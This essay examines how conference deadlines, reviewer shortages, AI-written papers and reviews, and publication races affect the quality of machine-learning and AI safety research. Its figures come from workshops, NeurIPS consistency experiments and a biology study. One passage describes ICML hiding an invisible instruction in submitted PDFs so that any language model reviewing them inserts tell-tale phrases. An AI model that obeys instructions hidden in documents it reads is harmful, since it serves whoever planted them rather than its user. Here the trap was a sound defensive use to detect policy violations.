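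How much the feedback helps depends on where the paper goes next. If the monitor team had also submitted to NeurIPS, the workshop's decision would have come on 12 June, too late to change the submitted text, though the comments might still have suggested experiments for the rebuttal. A team that had skipped NeurIPS and was aiming for ICLR would have had 15 weeks until the 25 September deadline, enough to run the missing seeds and then spend several weeks tuning baselines.

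The NeurIPS workshops fit the conference calendar less well. Their suggested submission date, 29 August, was four weeks before the ICLR deadline, but decisions weren't due until four days after it. A team sending the same work to both would have had to submit to ICLR without the workshop's comments, unless the organisers sent them early. The team could still have used the comments in November, when ICLR allows revisions, or for an ICML submission in January.

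Workshops offer feedback in person as well as written reviews. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the NeurIPS 2025 edition drew more than 600 people. Talking with attendees at a poster for an afternoon might well reveal a missing baseline that three reviewers overlooked. For the monitor team, that conversation would have happened at ICML in July, 11 weeks before the ICLR deadline. At NeurIPS, it happens in mid-December, about six weeks before the ICML deadline.

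### How many papers get in

Conferences publish acceptance rates for workshop proposals, which are easy to mistake for acceptance rates for papers. Neu and Paquette (2026), the two chairs, write in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that ICML chose its 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 proposals a year earlier. They judged that about 70 would have made great workshops, but had to cut some for lack of space. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for 2026. The proposals compete for rooms, and this competition has no bearing on how strictly the organisers of the chosen workshops then select papers.

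ICML's organisers warned that a workshop proposal on "AI Safety" would probably not stand out, so safety papers are spread across narrower workshops. The 2026 list included workshops on pluralistic alignment, technical AI governance, the safety and security of AI agents, mechanistic interpretability, and failures in agents.

Organisers' figures for papers are scarcer, and the clearest come from small meetings outside the three big conferences. TRUST-AI accepted 37 short papers and eight position papers from 60 submissions, or 75%. A 2024 safety workshop accepted eight of its 11 submissions, or 73%, and its organisers welcomed papers that IJCAI, a general AI conference, had rejected. By this measure, both are far easier to get into than a main track that accepts about 27% of submissions.

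The ICML 2026 interpretability workshop looks like the opposite case. (Not every interpretability paper is a safety paper, though many are.) The workshop received 801 submissions, as many as a small conference, compared with 320 for the previous edition seven months earlier and 143 for the first in 2024. According to ICLR, the organisers of its 40 workshops in 2025 expected 3,685 submissions in total, or about 92 each.

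ICML's interpretability workshop probably accepted a larger share of submissions than the main track, which accepted 26.6%. ICML gave the workshop roughly 200 places for in-person posters, enough for 25% of its 801 submissions. The programme chairs didn't want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they also accepted papers as virtual posters if the area chairs judged that they met the workshop's standard. If all 200 places were filled, about 13 virtual posters would have been enough to match the main track's rate, and the chairs are unlikely to have created a new category for so few papers.

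Even a rate well below ICML's wouldn't have shown that the standard was high, because an acceptance rate depends on who submits as well as on what the organisers demand. Suppose a workshop gets 320 submissions and accepts the best 160. The next time, it gets the same 320 plus 481 much weaker ones, and accepts the same 160. Its acceptance rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, but its standard hasn't changed. The small safety workshops may have accepted most of their submissions because a few specialists sent in solid work.

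Authors can also try more than once. Because workshop papers are non-archival, some organisers accept work that is appearing at other workshops too. If three workshops would each accept a given paper with a probability of 40%, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one says yes is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 78%

The true figure would be lower because real decisions aren't independent, since a paper's weaknesses count against it at every workshop. But getting into at least one workshop is clearly easier than any single workshop's acceptance rate suggests.

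Some teams choose workshops because they suit the work. *Summary* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes six papers by MIRI's governance team at a single ICML 2026 workshop. One argues that the longer states delay, the more they risk losing the option to govern AI. Another examines whether training a model across scattered computers would undermine controls on computing power. Such arguments don't need experiments repeated with five random seeds, and a workshop on AI governance is a natural place to find people who can criticise them.

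### AI-generated text at the interpretability workshop

Much of the growth in submissions seems to have come from papers written largely by language models. The interpretability workshop's programme chairs, who are specialists, read hundreds of abstracts and often couldn't work out what one claimed even after three readings. They then tried to measure the problem using submissions and reviews from all three editions.

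They used Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model produced a piece of text. They divided each paper into chunks and flagged each chunk that scored above 0.75. A paper's overall score was the percentage of its chunks that were flagged. They scored reviews the same way, but those scores are cruder because most reviews are only a few chunks long.

The method came from an analysis of the 2026 position-paper track at NeurIPS, which is for papers that argue for a view. Pangram gave 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) a score of 100%. Its false-positive rate in audits was below 0.1%, so if people had written all 969 papers, it should have given that score to about one at most. To check the detector further, the NeurIPS team ran it on papers from a 2022 conference, which were written before ChatGPT existed.

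AI-generated writing became more common over the three editions of the interpretability workshop, in reviews as well as papers. In 2024 nearly all reviews read as human-written, but by 2026 half had at least one chunk flagged as AI-generated and 17% were flagged throughout. If each paper had three reviews and the fully flagged ones were distributed at random, about 43% of papers would have received at least one.

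The chairs also found that single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, accounting for roughly a quarter of the total growth. The share of submissions whose first author had another first-author paper in the same edition rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both groups of papers had more flagged text than average.

Papers with a lot of flagged text did much worse in selection. Over 90% of spotlights, the papers the workshop singled out as its best, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. Rejected and desk-rejected papers had the most flagged text, and the other groups fell in between. The workshop therefore did not accept everything that looked like a paper, which is evidence against its bar being very low.

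The screening process probably produced part of this pattern, however. Before review began, the chairs ran two automatic checks, one for abstracts that Pangram scored as heavily AI-generated and one for references to publications that don't exist. A chair then looked at every flagged paper, and the chairs desk-rejected 59 of the 801, only for an incomprehensible abstract or blatant fabrication. Since Pangram helped choose which papers the chairs examined, desk-rejected papers would be expected to score high on it. This can't explain the later rejections, but reviewers may have marked papers down because the prose sounded like a chatbot, whatever they thought of the experiments.

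For papers that the detector classed as AI-generated, human-written reviews gave an average recommendation of 3.08 and AI-generated reviews gave 3.82. The two kinds of reviewer may have received different papers, so the chairs also looked at 24 AI-generated papers that had at least one review of each kind. On these papers, the AI-generated reviews were 1.38 points more favourable, and they were also more favourable on all four component ratings. The sample is small, and the comparison excludes every paper and review the detector was unsure about. But if the effect is real, AI-generated papers had a better chance when reviewers used AI to write their reviews.

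The chairs acknowledge that the measure has a more basic limit because it detects only a style of writing. A researcher who did six months of careful experiments and then had a model tidy up the English could get a high score, which is a particular risk for people whose first language isn't English. Someone who let an agent run every experiment and then wrote the paper by hand would get a low score. The false-positive rate from the audits may also not be exactly the same for text extracted from technical PDFs. The workshop's own 2024 papers are an imperfect check on that, because ChatGPT was already in wide use. Pangram's chief executive provided free credits for the analysis, which the chairs did themselves.

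Flagged text doesn't measure haste either, because the detector can't distinguish a model's write-up of a long project from a paper that an agent produced in an afternoon. Invented references are better evidence, since an author who had spent even an hour checking the bibliography would have caught them. If Raffel is right that an agent can now produce a plausible workshop paper in a few hours, a later deadline would do little to improve such papers, because their authors weren't short of time. The papers also make work for everyone else. Giving three reviews to each of the 742 papers that survived desk rejection would take 2,226 reviews. Under the NeurIPS limit of three papers per person, a one-day meeting would need at least 742 reviewers.

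The Pluralistic Alignment organisers handled their own surge in submissions by requiring at least one author per submission to act as a reviewer. If one author per paper reviews three papers, every paper can get three reviews. But this means anyone who submits a paper can become a reviewer, including people submitting their first.

### Three-month projects

Many newcomers to safety research write their first paper in a training programme. MATS, LASR Labs and SPAR match participants with experienced supervisors for projects of about three months, and some MATS participants stay longer. A workshop is an obvious target for these projects. A three-month project that began on 1 June 2026 would have ended just as NeurIPS workshop papers were due, four weeks before the ICLR deadline. In that time, participants would have had to choose a question, learn the tools, run the experiments and write the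 paper.

These projects would have an end date even if conferences abolished their deadlines. If a participant drops the second and third seeds in the last week, the programme's end date may be a bigger cause than the NeurIPS deadline. A workshop can help because the participant can present an early result from one seed, and say so, without passing it off as a finished study. But participants may also be tempted to stop there, since a workshop acceptance looks good on a job application even if nobody runs the other seeds.

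Paper counts from such programmes are a poor guide to quality unless they separate workshop acceptances from main-track ones and include the number of projects that never became papers. If every team in a programme gets into a workshop, the teams might be excellent, or the programme might just have picked workshops that accept three papers in four.

### What happens to workshop papers afterwards

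A low bar matters less if most authors later add the missing baselines and publish a full version than if most move on to another project and leave the rough paper as the only version. There appears to be no published count of how many safety workshop papers their authors later extend, correct or publish in a main track.

Someone could start by matching titles and authors on OpenReview, where most of these workshops collect their papers, to see which workshop papers reached a main track, but the matches would be hard to interpret. Authors change titles, and organisers don't always post the papers. ResponsibleFM's organisers published only the ones they accepted. A match also wouldn't show that the workshop had improved the paper. ICML had already accepted some papers before their authors submitted them to the ICML 2026 interpretability workshop, so matching would wrongly count them as papers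 that went from a workshop to a main track.

Corrections would be even harder to trace. A non-archival paper has no entry in the proceedings where anyone could attach a notice, so an author who finds a bug might replace the file on arXiv, mention the bug in a later paper, or do nothing.

It would be more useful to take safety papers that started at a workshop and later appeared in a main track, and compare the headline result, number of seeds and lead over the best baseline in the two versions. If the monitor's ten-point lead at the workshop fell to four points in the proceedings, and most other papers had similar drops, that would show how much the early versions had overstated their results. Even then, the comparison would miss every project whose lead vanished, because its authors would probably not have written a second version.

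## Do reviewers catch hurried work when all papers arrive at once?

Main-track reviewers usually have longer than workshop reviewers, but they all work in the same few weeks. If the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 had arrived evenly through the year, about 415 a week would have needed reviewers. Someone willing to review four papers a year could then have taken one every three months, instead of getting all four at once after a single deadline. NeurIPS gave its 2026 reviewers 28 days, from 29 May to 25 June. Reviewing the 2025 papers in that much time would mean handling about 5,400 a week, thirteen times the even rate.

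When all papers arrive at once, the year's total reviewing work stays the same, but organisers need far more reviewers at the same time, and those reviewers are often busy with their own papers. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) point out in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* that many reviewers are also authors at the same conference. Reviewing also clashes with other conferences' deadlines. In 2026, NeurIPS reviewers began their discussion with authors on 27 July, one day before the AAAI deadline.

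### Finding enough reviewers

NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, about one per paper. If each paper needs four reviews, each reviewer has to write about 4.2 on average. The 1,663 area chairs averaged 13 papers each, and the 199 senior area chairs who supervised them averaged 108. In *Want Better ML Reviews?*, Zhong (2026) reports that senior area chairs averaged about 80 a year earlier, and argues that few of them can study the reviews of so many papers, so they are tempted to rely on the scores.

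The NeurIPS chairs said growth made their 2025 reviews noisier in several ways. They had to recruit more area chairs from people who nominated themselves, so more were doing the job for the first time. They also relied less on reviewers' bids for papers and more on automatic matching, because some people had used fake accounts or colluded to review each other's work. They thought the automatic matching probably added errors of its own. They found it especially hard to cover new topics, which have few established experts. AI safety is growing quickly enough that it may well have this problem, but the chairs didn't report on it separately.

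Other conferences made similar compromises. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that submissions to AAAI's 2026 conference roughly doubled to nearly 29,000, while its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. The average load may have fallen, but at least two-thirds of the committee was new. Zhong notes that AAAI told reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their expertise. ICML drafted many of its 2026 reviewers from its authors, and expected people with four or more submissions to review unless exempt. Zhong suspects that drafted reviewers write rushed, formulaic reviews, but offers no measurement.

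ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language-processing conferences in several rounds a year, gives the clearest figures on a shortage of reviewers in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). Between the January and May rounds, submissions rose 62%, from 10,518 to 17,087. The number of reviewers rose 23%, and only nine area chairs were added, so the average area chair's load rose from about seven papers to twelve. The organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers, assigned more reviews to authors with several submissions, and warned that quality might suffer. They also asked authors to use the quieter rounds in future. Having several deadlines a year evidently doesn't prevent a peak if authors favour the same one.

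### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice tested how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as chairs of the 2014 conference and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about 10% of submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees, whose reviewers didn't know which papers were duplicates. Authors answered each set of reviews separately, and NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee did. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, describes a larger version in which the area chairs didn't know about the duplicates either.

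| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected rate if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

Two committees that accepted papers at random would disagree on a fraction 2 × a × (1 − a) of them, where a is the acceptance rate. With 22.7% of papers accepted in 2021, this comes to 35.1%. The actual committees disagreed less often, but different reviewers would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

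Some of this disagreement was mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go up or down a level, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting these near misses as disagreements, the 2021 rate fell to 16%. But the 580 papers in the table include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Withdrawn papers can't produce a disagreement, and without them the rate is 26.6%.

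Luck matters more for a borderline paper than the overall disagreement rate suggests. If each committee has an even chance of accepting the paper, the two will disagree half the time. The 2021 counts fit a crude model in which committees always reject 54% of papers and toss a coin for the other 46%. The model has two adjustable numbers and the table supplies two independent proportions, so a good fit was guaranteed and doesn't show that the model is true. It also assumes that no paper is certain to be accepted. This is more plausible than it sounds, because each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other had picked as spotlights, the conference's second-highest honour.

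If the hypothetical team's monitor paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each conference, sending it unchanged to three gives it up to an 87.5% chance of getting into at least one, as with the three workshops. The team therefore has some reason to resubmit it unchanged and hope for kinder reviewers.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs why the committees had disagreed, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the paper was borderline and there was no real dispute. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a wrong proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered them fatally flawed.

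These experiments are now old, and the conferences have grown a great deal since. The newest comparable estimate comes from *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), which uses 134,912 public reviews of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang fitted a statistical model that splits the scores into differences between papers and noise from reviewers, then used it to simulate two new sets of scores for each paper. A rule learned from past decisions turned each set into an acceptance or a rejection. With the usual number of reviewers for each year, the two simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers.

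Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers. Simulated committees of four, the most likely number at NeurIPS that year, disagreed 21.9% of the time, while the real committees disagreed 26.6% of the time. Adding some randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the simulated rate to 25.7%, which suggests that part of the luck comes from who makes the final decision. Huang calls the estimates exploratory.

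For ICLR 2025, the simulation's estimated disagreement rose from 24.2% with four reviewers per paper to 26.7% with three and 30.3% with two. A shortage that reduced the number of reviewers from four to three would therefore make decisions slightly more random, assuming the remaining reviewers worked as carefully as before.

### Reviewers with deadlines of their own

Some reviewers also miss their deadlines. In 2014, reviews were due on 21 July, and the authors' reply period began on 4 August. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviews submitted before the deadline with those submitted between the two dates. Late reviewers rated their confidence about 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale, scored papers higher for quality, and wrote reviews that were around 4% shorter. All three differences were statistically significant. Late reviewers also scored papers slightly higher for likely impact, but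 that difference could have been due to chance.

We would expect this pattern if late reviewers were in a hurry, and so read the papers less closely, felt less sure and gave the authors the benefit of the doubt. But only some of the late reviewers had received the paper at the start and needed chasing. Others received it late, perhaps because the first reviewer had dropped out, and may have begun work the same day. These replacements might have been less confident simply because the organisers had already asked the best-qualified people.

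Separating these explanations would require knowing when each reviewer received the paper. If the problem is too little time, late replacements should be less confident than original reviewers with the same expertise. If it is procrastination, the gap in confidence should appear among reviewers who had the paper from the start. Comparing reviews of the same paper would also help, since papers that nobody wants to review may differ from the rest.

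The effects were small, around 5% each. The correlation between the two committees' scores fell as late reviews came in and recovered during the discussion, but there were too few papers to rule out chance. Late replacement reviewers are still a normal part of the process. NeurIPS set aside 6 to 13 July 2026 for emergency reviews, so a replacement who started on the first day had about a week, compared with four weeks for an ordinary reviewer.

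Reviewers can also tire later, during the discussion with authors. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange, while staying silent or critical in their private discussion with the area chair. The fixed schedule also meant that authors couldn't respond to new problems an area chair found after the rebuttal. The NeurIPS chairs said that allowing this fairly would have taken several more weeks.

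### How rejected papers add to the pile

Martínez-Rubio and Pokutta (2025), in *Queueing to publish in AI (and CS)*, work out what happens if every rejected paper goes straight to the next conference. Suppose authors write N new papers for each conference, and each conference accepts a share p of everything submitted. If x papers are in the pool this time, the next pool is

x(1 − p) + N

The pool stops growing when conferences accept as many papers as authors add each round, so that xp = N and x = N/p. With 5,000 new papers per round and a 25% acceptance rate, the pool settles at 20,000. If conferences cut the rate to 20%, the pool grows to 25,000, but they still accept 5,000 papers per round once it settles. The lower rate makes authors wait longer and gives reviewers 25% more work, but doesn't keep any papers out.

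The weakest assumption is that nobody gives up. If every paper has the same chance of acceptance and authors stop after T attempts, the pool settles at

N × (1 − (1 − p)^T) / p

With the same 5,000 new papers and 25% acceptance rate, there would be about 11,600 submissions if authors submit each paper up to three times, and 16,400 if they submit it up to six times. That is still two or three times the number of new papers.

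Martínez-Rubio and Pokutta also simulate a mix of 15% great, 70% average and 15% bad papers, with chances of acceptance in the ratio 15 to 5 to 1. Authors give up on a paper after six rounds. Lowering the acceptance rate from 35% to 20% raises the share of bad papers that authors abandon from about 60% to 77%, and the share of average papers from about 4% to 24%. With 5,000 new papers per round, the stricter rate keeps out roughly 130 more bad papers and 700 more average ones, and gives reviewers 46% more work. Martínez-Rubio and Pokutta call this a toy model and aren't sure its conclusions hold for real conferences. They also note that a lower bar might encourage people to submit weaker papers.

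Real authors do give up or submit elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680, of which 427 had appeared at another venue or a later NeurIPS. AAAI, whose deadline came six days after the NeurIPS decisions, published 72 of them, more than any other venue. ICML, ICLR and later editions of NeurIPS together published only 61. A search for published papers misses resubmissions that were rejected again, and some authors changed their titles, so the true number of resubmissions was higher. Even so, a pool shared by three conferences loses many papers to other venues.

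Resubmission can't explain the recent surge by itself. ICML turned down about 18,100 papers in 2026. Even if all of them had gone straight to NeurIPS, they would make up less than half of the roughly 40,000 papers Raffel reported there. The rest were new or had come from other conferences.

In the model, authors resubmit a rejected paper unchanged, but for hurried work it matters whether they improve it first. If the monitor team runs the missing seeds after a rejection, the extra reviews have done some good. Otherwise, another four reviewers spend their time looking for the same faults. Kim and colleagues complain that some authors deliberately submit unfinished work to get free advice. This also takes up reviewers' time, but it suggests that those authors intend to revise.

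### Reviews written with AI

A reviewer with four papers and little time can now ask a language model to write the reviews. After complaints about this at ICLR 2026, the conference announced that it would use detection software to find suspicious reviews. Area chairs would then check those reviews for concrete faults, such as false claims or invented references. The announcement included no estimate of how many reviews were involved.

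ICML 2026 produced better numbers. It had two policies, one banning AI from reviewing and one allowing reviewers to use it to understand papers and polish their prose. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains that the organisers enforced the ban by hiding an instruction in each submitted PDF, invisible to human readers. It told any language model to include in its review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000, so both were very unlikely to appear by chance. Of the reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, 506 submitted 795 reviews containing the phrases, about 1% of all reviews at the conference.

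The true number was almost certainly higher. The trap worked mainly on people who gave a model the whole PDF and copied its answer, and most reviewers could have learned about it because it was public for nearly the entire review period. The 1% is also a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed some help from AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one use that it didn't allow. The survey received 1,486 responses from more than 17,000 reviewers, so the rates among everyone else could be quite different.

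ICML also assigned the two policies at random for some papers and reviewers. The looser policy made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. At the interpretability workshop, AI-generated reviews were much more favourable to AI-generated papers. The two results may be compatible, because the ICML experiment measured the effect of *permission* to use AI, and many people ignored the ban. If 22.5% of one group and 60% of the other used a model, and using one raised a score by 0.4 points, the groups' average scores would differ by only 0.15 points. The workshop's AI-generated reviews were also written entirely by a model, whereas a reviewer who is allowed to use AI may only polish a paragraph.

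AI-written reviews may not be worse at finding faults. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they tried. They also cite two smaller comparisons at medical journals, one of which favoured the human reviewers. Models also don't tire as they review more papers. But when reviewers use AI secretly, an area chair who sees four reviews may think four people have read the paper when only two have.

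### What a reviewer can see

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time has to judge a paper mostly from its text, and some shortcuts leave no trace there.

| Weakness | Visible in the paper | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Single seed | No number of runs and no error bars | Other runs that the team left out |
| Untuned baseline | No account of how the team chose its settings | How hard the team really tried |
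| Missing baseline | Its absence, if the reviewer knows the method exists | How well it would have done |
| Bug in the code | Results that contradict each other | Most other bugs |

Suppose the monitor team reports 90% for its method and 80% for its baseline, but doesn't say how many runs it did. A reviewer can spot the omission in a minute and ask for more seeds. But the reviewer can't tell from the results table whether the team tried only one setting or tried ten and reported the best.

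Software that reads only the manuscript can apparently find some of the visible gaps. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, authors could get private feedback from an AI tool made by Google. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 31% of responding authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of this feedback. Authors who found the tool useful were probably more likely to respond, and the new experiments may not have been extra seeds or better baselines. Still, authors could fill these gaps before any reviewer saw the paper.

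Reviewers of the same paper notice different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to divide 2,319 reviews from the 2021 experiment into separate points and group those that raised the same issue. The reviews covered 298 papers, typically with seven or eight reviewers each. Reviewers raised an average of 27 issues per paper, and 81% of the issues appeared in only one review.

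With so little overlap, more reviewers would presumably have found more issues. Liu and colleagues estimated how many with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen:

total = S + ((m − 1) / m) × f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

Here S is the number of issues found, m is the number of reviewers, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of issues that exactly one and exactly two reviewers raised. If eight reviewers find 27 issues, 22 of them raised once and three raised twice, the estimated total is about 78. A reviewer who raises five has therefore raised around 6% of the issues. Liu and colleagues' averages were 6.4% for one reviewer and 18% for a committee of three or four.

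The issues include small complaints and even praise, so the 82% isn't the share of serious flaws that a committee misses. The overlap would also look smaller than it was if the model failed to recognise two comments as the same. But a reviewer who asks about seeds may well be the only one to do so, and then the point is easily overlooked. Area chairs mentioned 5.7% of the issues raised by one reviewer in their decision notes, 27% of those raised by two, and 57% of those raised by three or more. Whether the paper's text supported a criticism made no detectable difference to whether they mentioned it.

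Reviewers also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues had a model check reviewers' criticisms of 101 papers against the papers' text. Among the criticisms that the text could settle, the model found that the paper contradicted 18%. In 89% of the contradicted criticisms, the reviewer said that something was missing. But the model read the final versions, so some reviewers may have been right about a missing baseline that the authors then added. The public data also contain only papers that NeurIPS accepted, so they can't show how often reviewers rejected papers for thin experiments.

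### Has volume made reviews worse?

Kim and colleagues write that the surge in submissions is "undoubtedly the main reason" for a decline in review quality, and Zhong calls the effects almost predictable. Both papers argue for reform and give plausible reasons, but neither measures a decline caused by volume.

Measurements of reviewer consistency don't clearly show an effect of submission volume. Submissions to NeurIPS rose more than fivefold between the two consistency experiments, yet the rate of disagreement went from 25.9% to 23.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence of more or less noise. However, the first experiment was small, and Huang puts the 95% interval for its disagreement rate at 19.2% to 32.6%, so a change of several points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

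Tran and colleagues found that reviewers at ICLR agreed less from 2017 to 2020. Huang's nine-year series also shows a drop in agreement, but most of it came between 2017 and 2018, with no steady trend afterward. If the number of reviewers is held at two per paper, the estimated rate of disagreement rises by 0.62 percentage points a year. About two-thirds of that rise comes from authors withdrawing more papers. Withdrawn papers tend to have scores so low that any committee would reject them, so removing them leaves a larger share of close calls. With them included, the rise is 0.21 points a year, which could easily be chance. ICLR also changed its scoring scale three times during the nine years, which makes any trend harder to interpret.

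Submissions to ICLR grew about 24-fold over the same period, so this is fairly good evidence that volume alone didn't make decisions much more random. It doesn't cover 2026, when submissions to NeurIPS roughly doubled in a year. It is also weak evidence about whether reviewers catch hurried work, because committees can agree without being accurate. If every reviewer stopped asking about random seeds, committees might agree as often as before, or even more often.

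ICLR's public reviews would allow a more direct test. Someone could take papers that report a single run, calculate what share of their reviewers objected to that, and compare the share from year to year. A falling share would suggest that reviewers under heavier loads were letting more of these papers through, especially if it fell most for reviewers with the most papers. Before 2024, the three conferences together accepted about a hundred or fewer safety papers a year, so the sample of safety papers for those years would be small.

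## Is the haste due to deadlines, careers or belief in short timelines?

A team that skips repeating an experiment with a second random seed the night before the NeurIPS deadline may be rushing for reasons besides the deadline. The first author may need an acceptance before applying for jobs, or the team may have heard that another group is building the same monitor. Some safety researchers also have *short timelines*, meaning they expect extremely capable AI within a few years, and may think a rough result now is more useful than a careful one later. Product releases can also add time pressure, because companies test models shortly before releasing them. And AI tools have made papers so easy to produce that some authors may never have planned to check theirs.

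These explanations differ in where they predict hurried work.

| Explanation | Hurried work should be most common in | It should be less common in |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Papers finished just before a deadline | Journals with rolling submission |
| Career value of papers | Work by people who need an acceptance soon, at any venue that counts | Work by people with secure jobs |
| Fear of being overtaken | Crowded topics, including preprints | Topics that few others study |
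| Short timelines | Forum posts and reports, even when the authors gain no credential | Work by people who expect powerful AI much later |
| Company releases | Reports that accompany a new model | Company research unrelated to a launch |
| Cheap AI-written papers | Recent papers at every venue | Papers from before the tools existed |

Only parts of this question have been tested. Authors tend to submit close to deadlines, but late submission correlates only very weakly with rejection, and there is still no comparison with journals that accept papers year-round. The best evidence on the fear of being scooped comes from biology. The other explanations rest on interviews, anecdotes and arguments.

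### What a month of delay costs

A simple calculation shows why a date should produce a different pattern from the other causes. Suppose the monitor team could spend another month on seeds and baselines. The month is worth it if it improves the paper by more than the delay costs. If the team's only worry is a rival, then

cost of a month's delay = r × L

where r is the chance that the rival publishes during that month and L is the share of the paper's value the team would lose. With r at 5% and L at 20%, the cost is 1%, so almost any useful check is worth the wait. If the team believes that coming second makes the paper worthless, the cost is 5%, and it will skip more checks.

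For a researcher with short timelines, the cost comes from the calendar. If a safety result will be useful for T more months, a month's delay loses 1/T of that time. This is about 4% for someone who expects two years and 0.4% for someone who expects twenty. (Both figures assume that the result is equally useful in every month, which is generous to the early ones if nobody adopts the method for a year.)

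The pressure from careers and from belief in short timelines changes little from week to week. Delay before a conference deadline has no penalty, but a team that misses the NeurIPS deadline by a day loses 20 weeks. If deadlines are the main cause of haste, faults should therefore cluster in the last days before them, whereas haste should be spread across the year if the other causes matter more.

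Deadlines and careers aren't fully separate causes, since few people would rush to meet a deadline if acceptance didn't help their careers. A rolling journal such as TMLR has no submission deadlines, but publishing in it still helps a career, so if its papers had as many single-seed results as conference papers, deadlines would look like a minor cause. Isolating the effect of careers would be harder, because a typical paper has both a student who needs a job and a supervisor who already has one.

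### Races to publish in biology

The most careful measurement of rushed science comes from *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a study of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein theorized that scientists weigh the benefit of more work against the risk that someone else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so they should also be the most rushed.

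Testing this required four measurements on 20,434 newly solved structures:

- **Promise:** the number of citations one would predict from facts known in advance, such as the species and how many papers already discussed the protein.
- **Competition:** whether a second team had already uploaded a near-identical structure when the first team's became public.
- **Speed:** the time between collecting the X-ray data and uploading the finished structure.
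- **Quality:** an index of three technical scores for how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them.

The study is unusual because it has a quality index. Machine learning has no such score, so researchers who study ICLR papers use acceptance or citations instead.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile for promise with proteins at the 10th. Excluding structures from the publicly funded groups described below, the more promising proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, against a base rate of about 6%. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months faster, out of roughly 1.8 years, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would take an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

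Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which predicts difficulty well, in case promising proteins are harder to solve. The result barely changed. When they compared structures from the same laboratory, the quality gap was still about half a standard deviation, so careless laboratories choosing fashionable proteins can't explain most of it.

Hill and Stein's best comparison used structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to upload many protein structures and who care less about being first. These groups also did somewhat worse on promising proteins, but their drop in quality was much smaller. Subtracting it from the other groups' drop leaves about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly 60% of that drop, which they attribute to competition. They think this estimate is probably too low, because the publicly funded groups may have raced a little too.

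In one experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined working on a project. Some were told that a rival was almost certainly working on it too, and others that there was almost certainly no rival. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without. But scores for the checks they planned, such as repeating key experiments, were only 3.4% lower in the group with a rival. Perhaps scientists can save six months without dropping much, or perhaps they don't like to admit what they would drop. Across ten fields, 8,237 researchers answered the same questions, with broadly similar results. None of the fields was machine learning, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied.

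### Does the biology result apply to machine learning?

Hill and Stein give three conditions for finding the same pattern elsewhere. Researchers must agree in advance on which projects are promising, coming second must hurt them, and extra time must improve the work.

The third condition fits random seeds and baselines well, since both improve with steady effort if the team spends the time on them. The first condition probably holds for popular safety topics, where a new model or tool gives hundreds of people the same idea at once. It holds less well for someone trying to open a new line of research.

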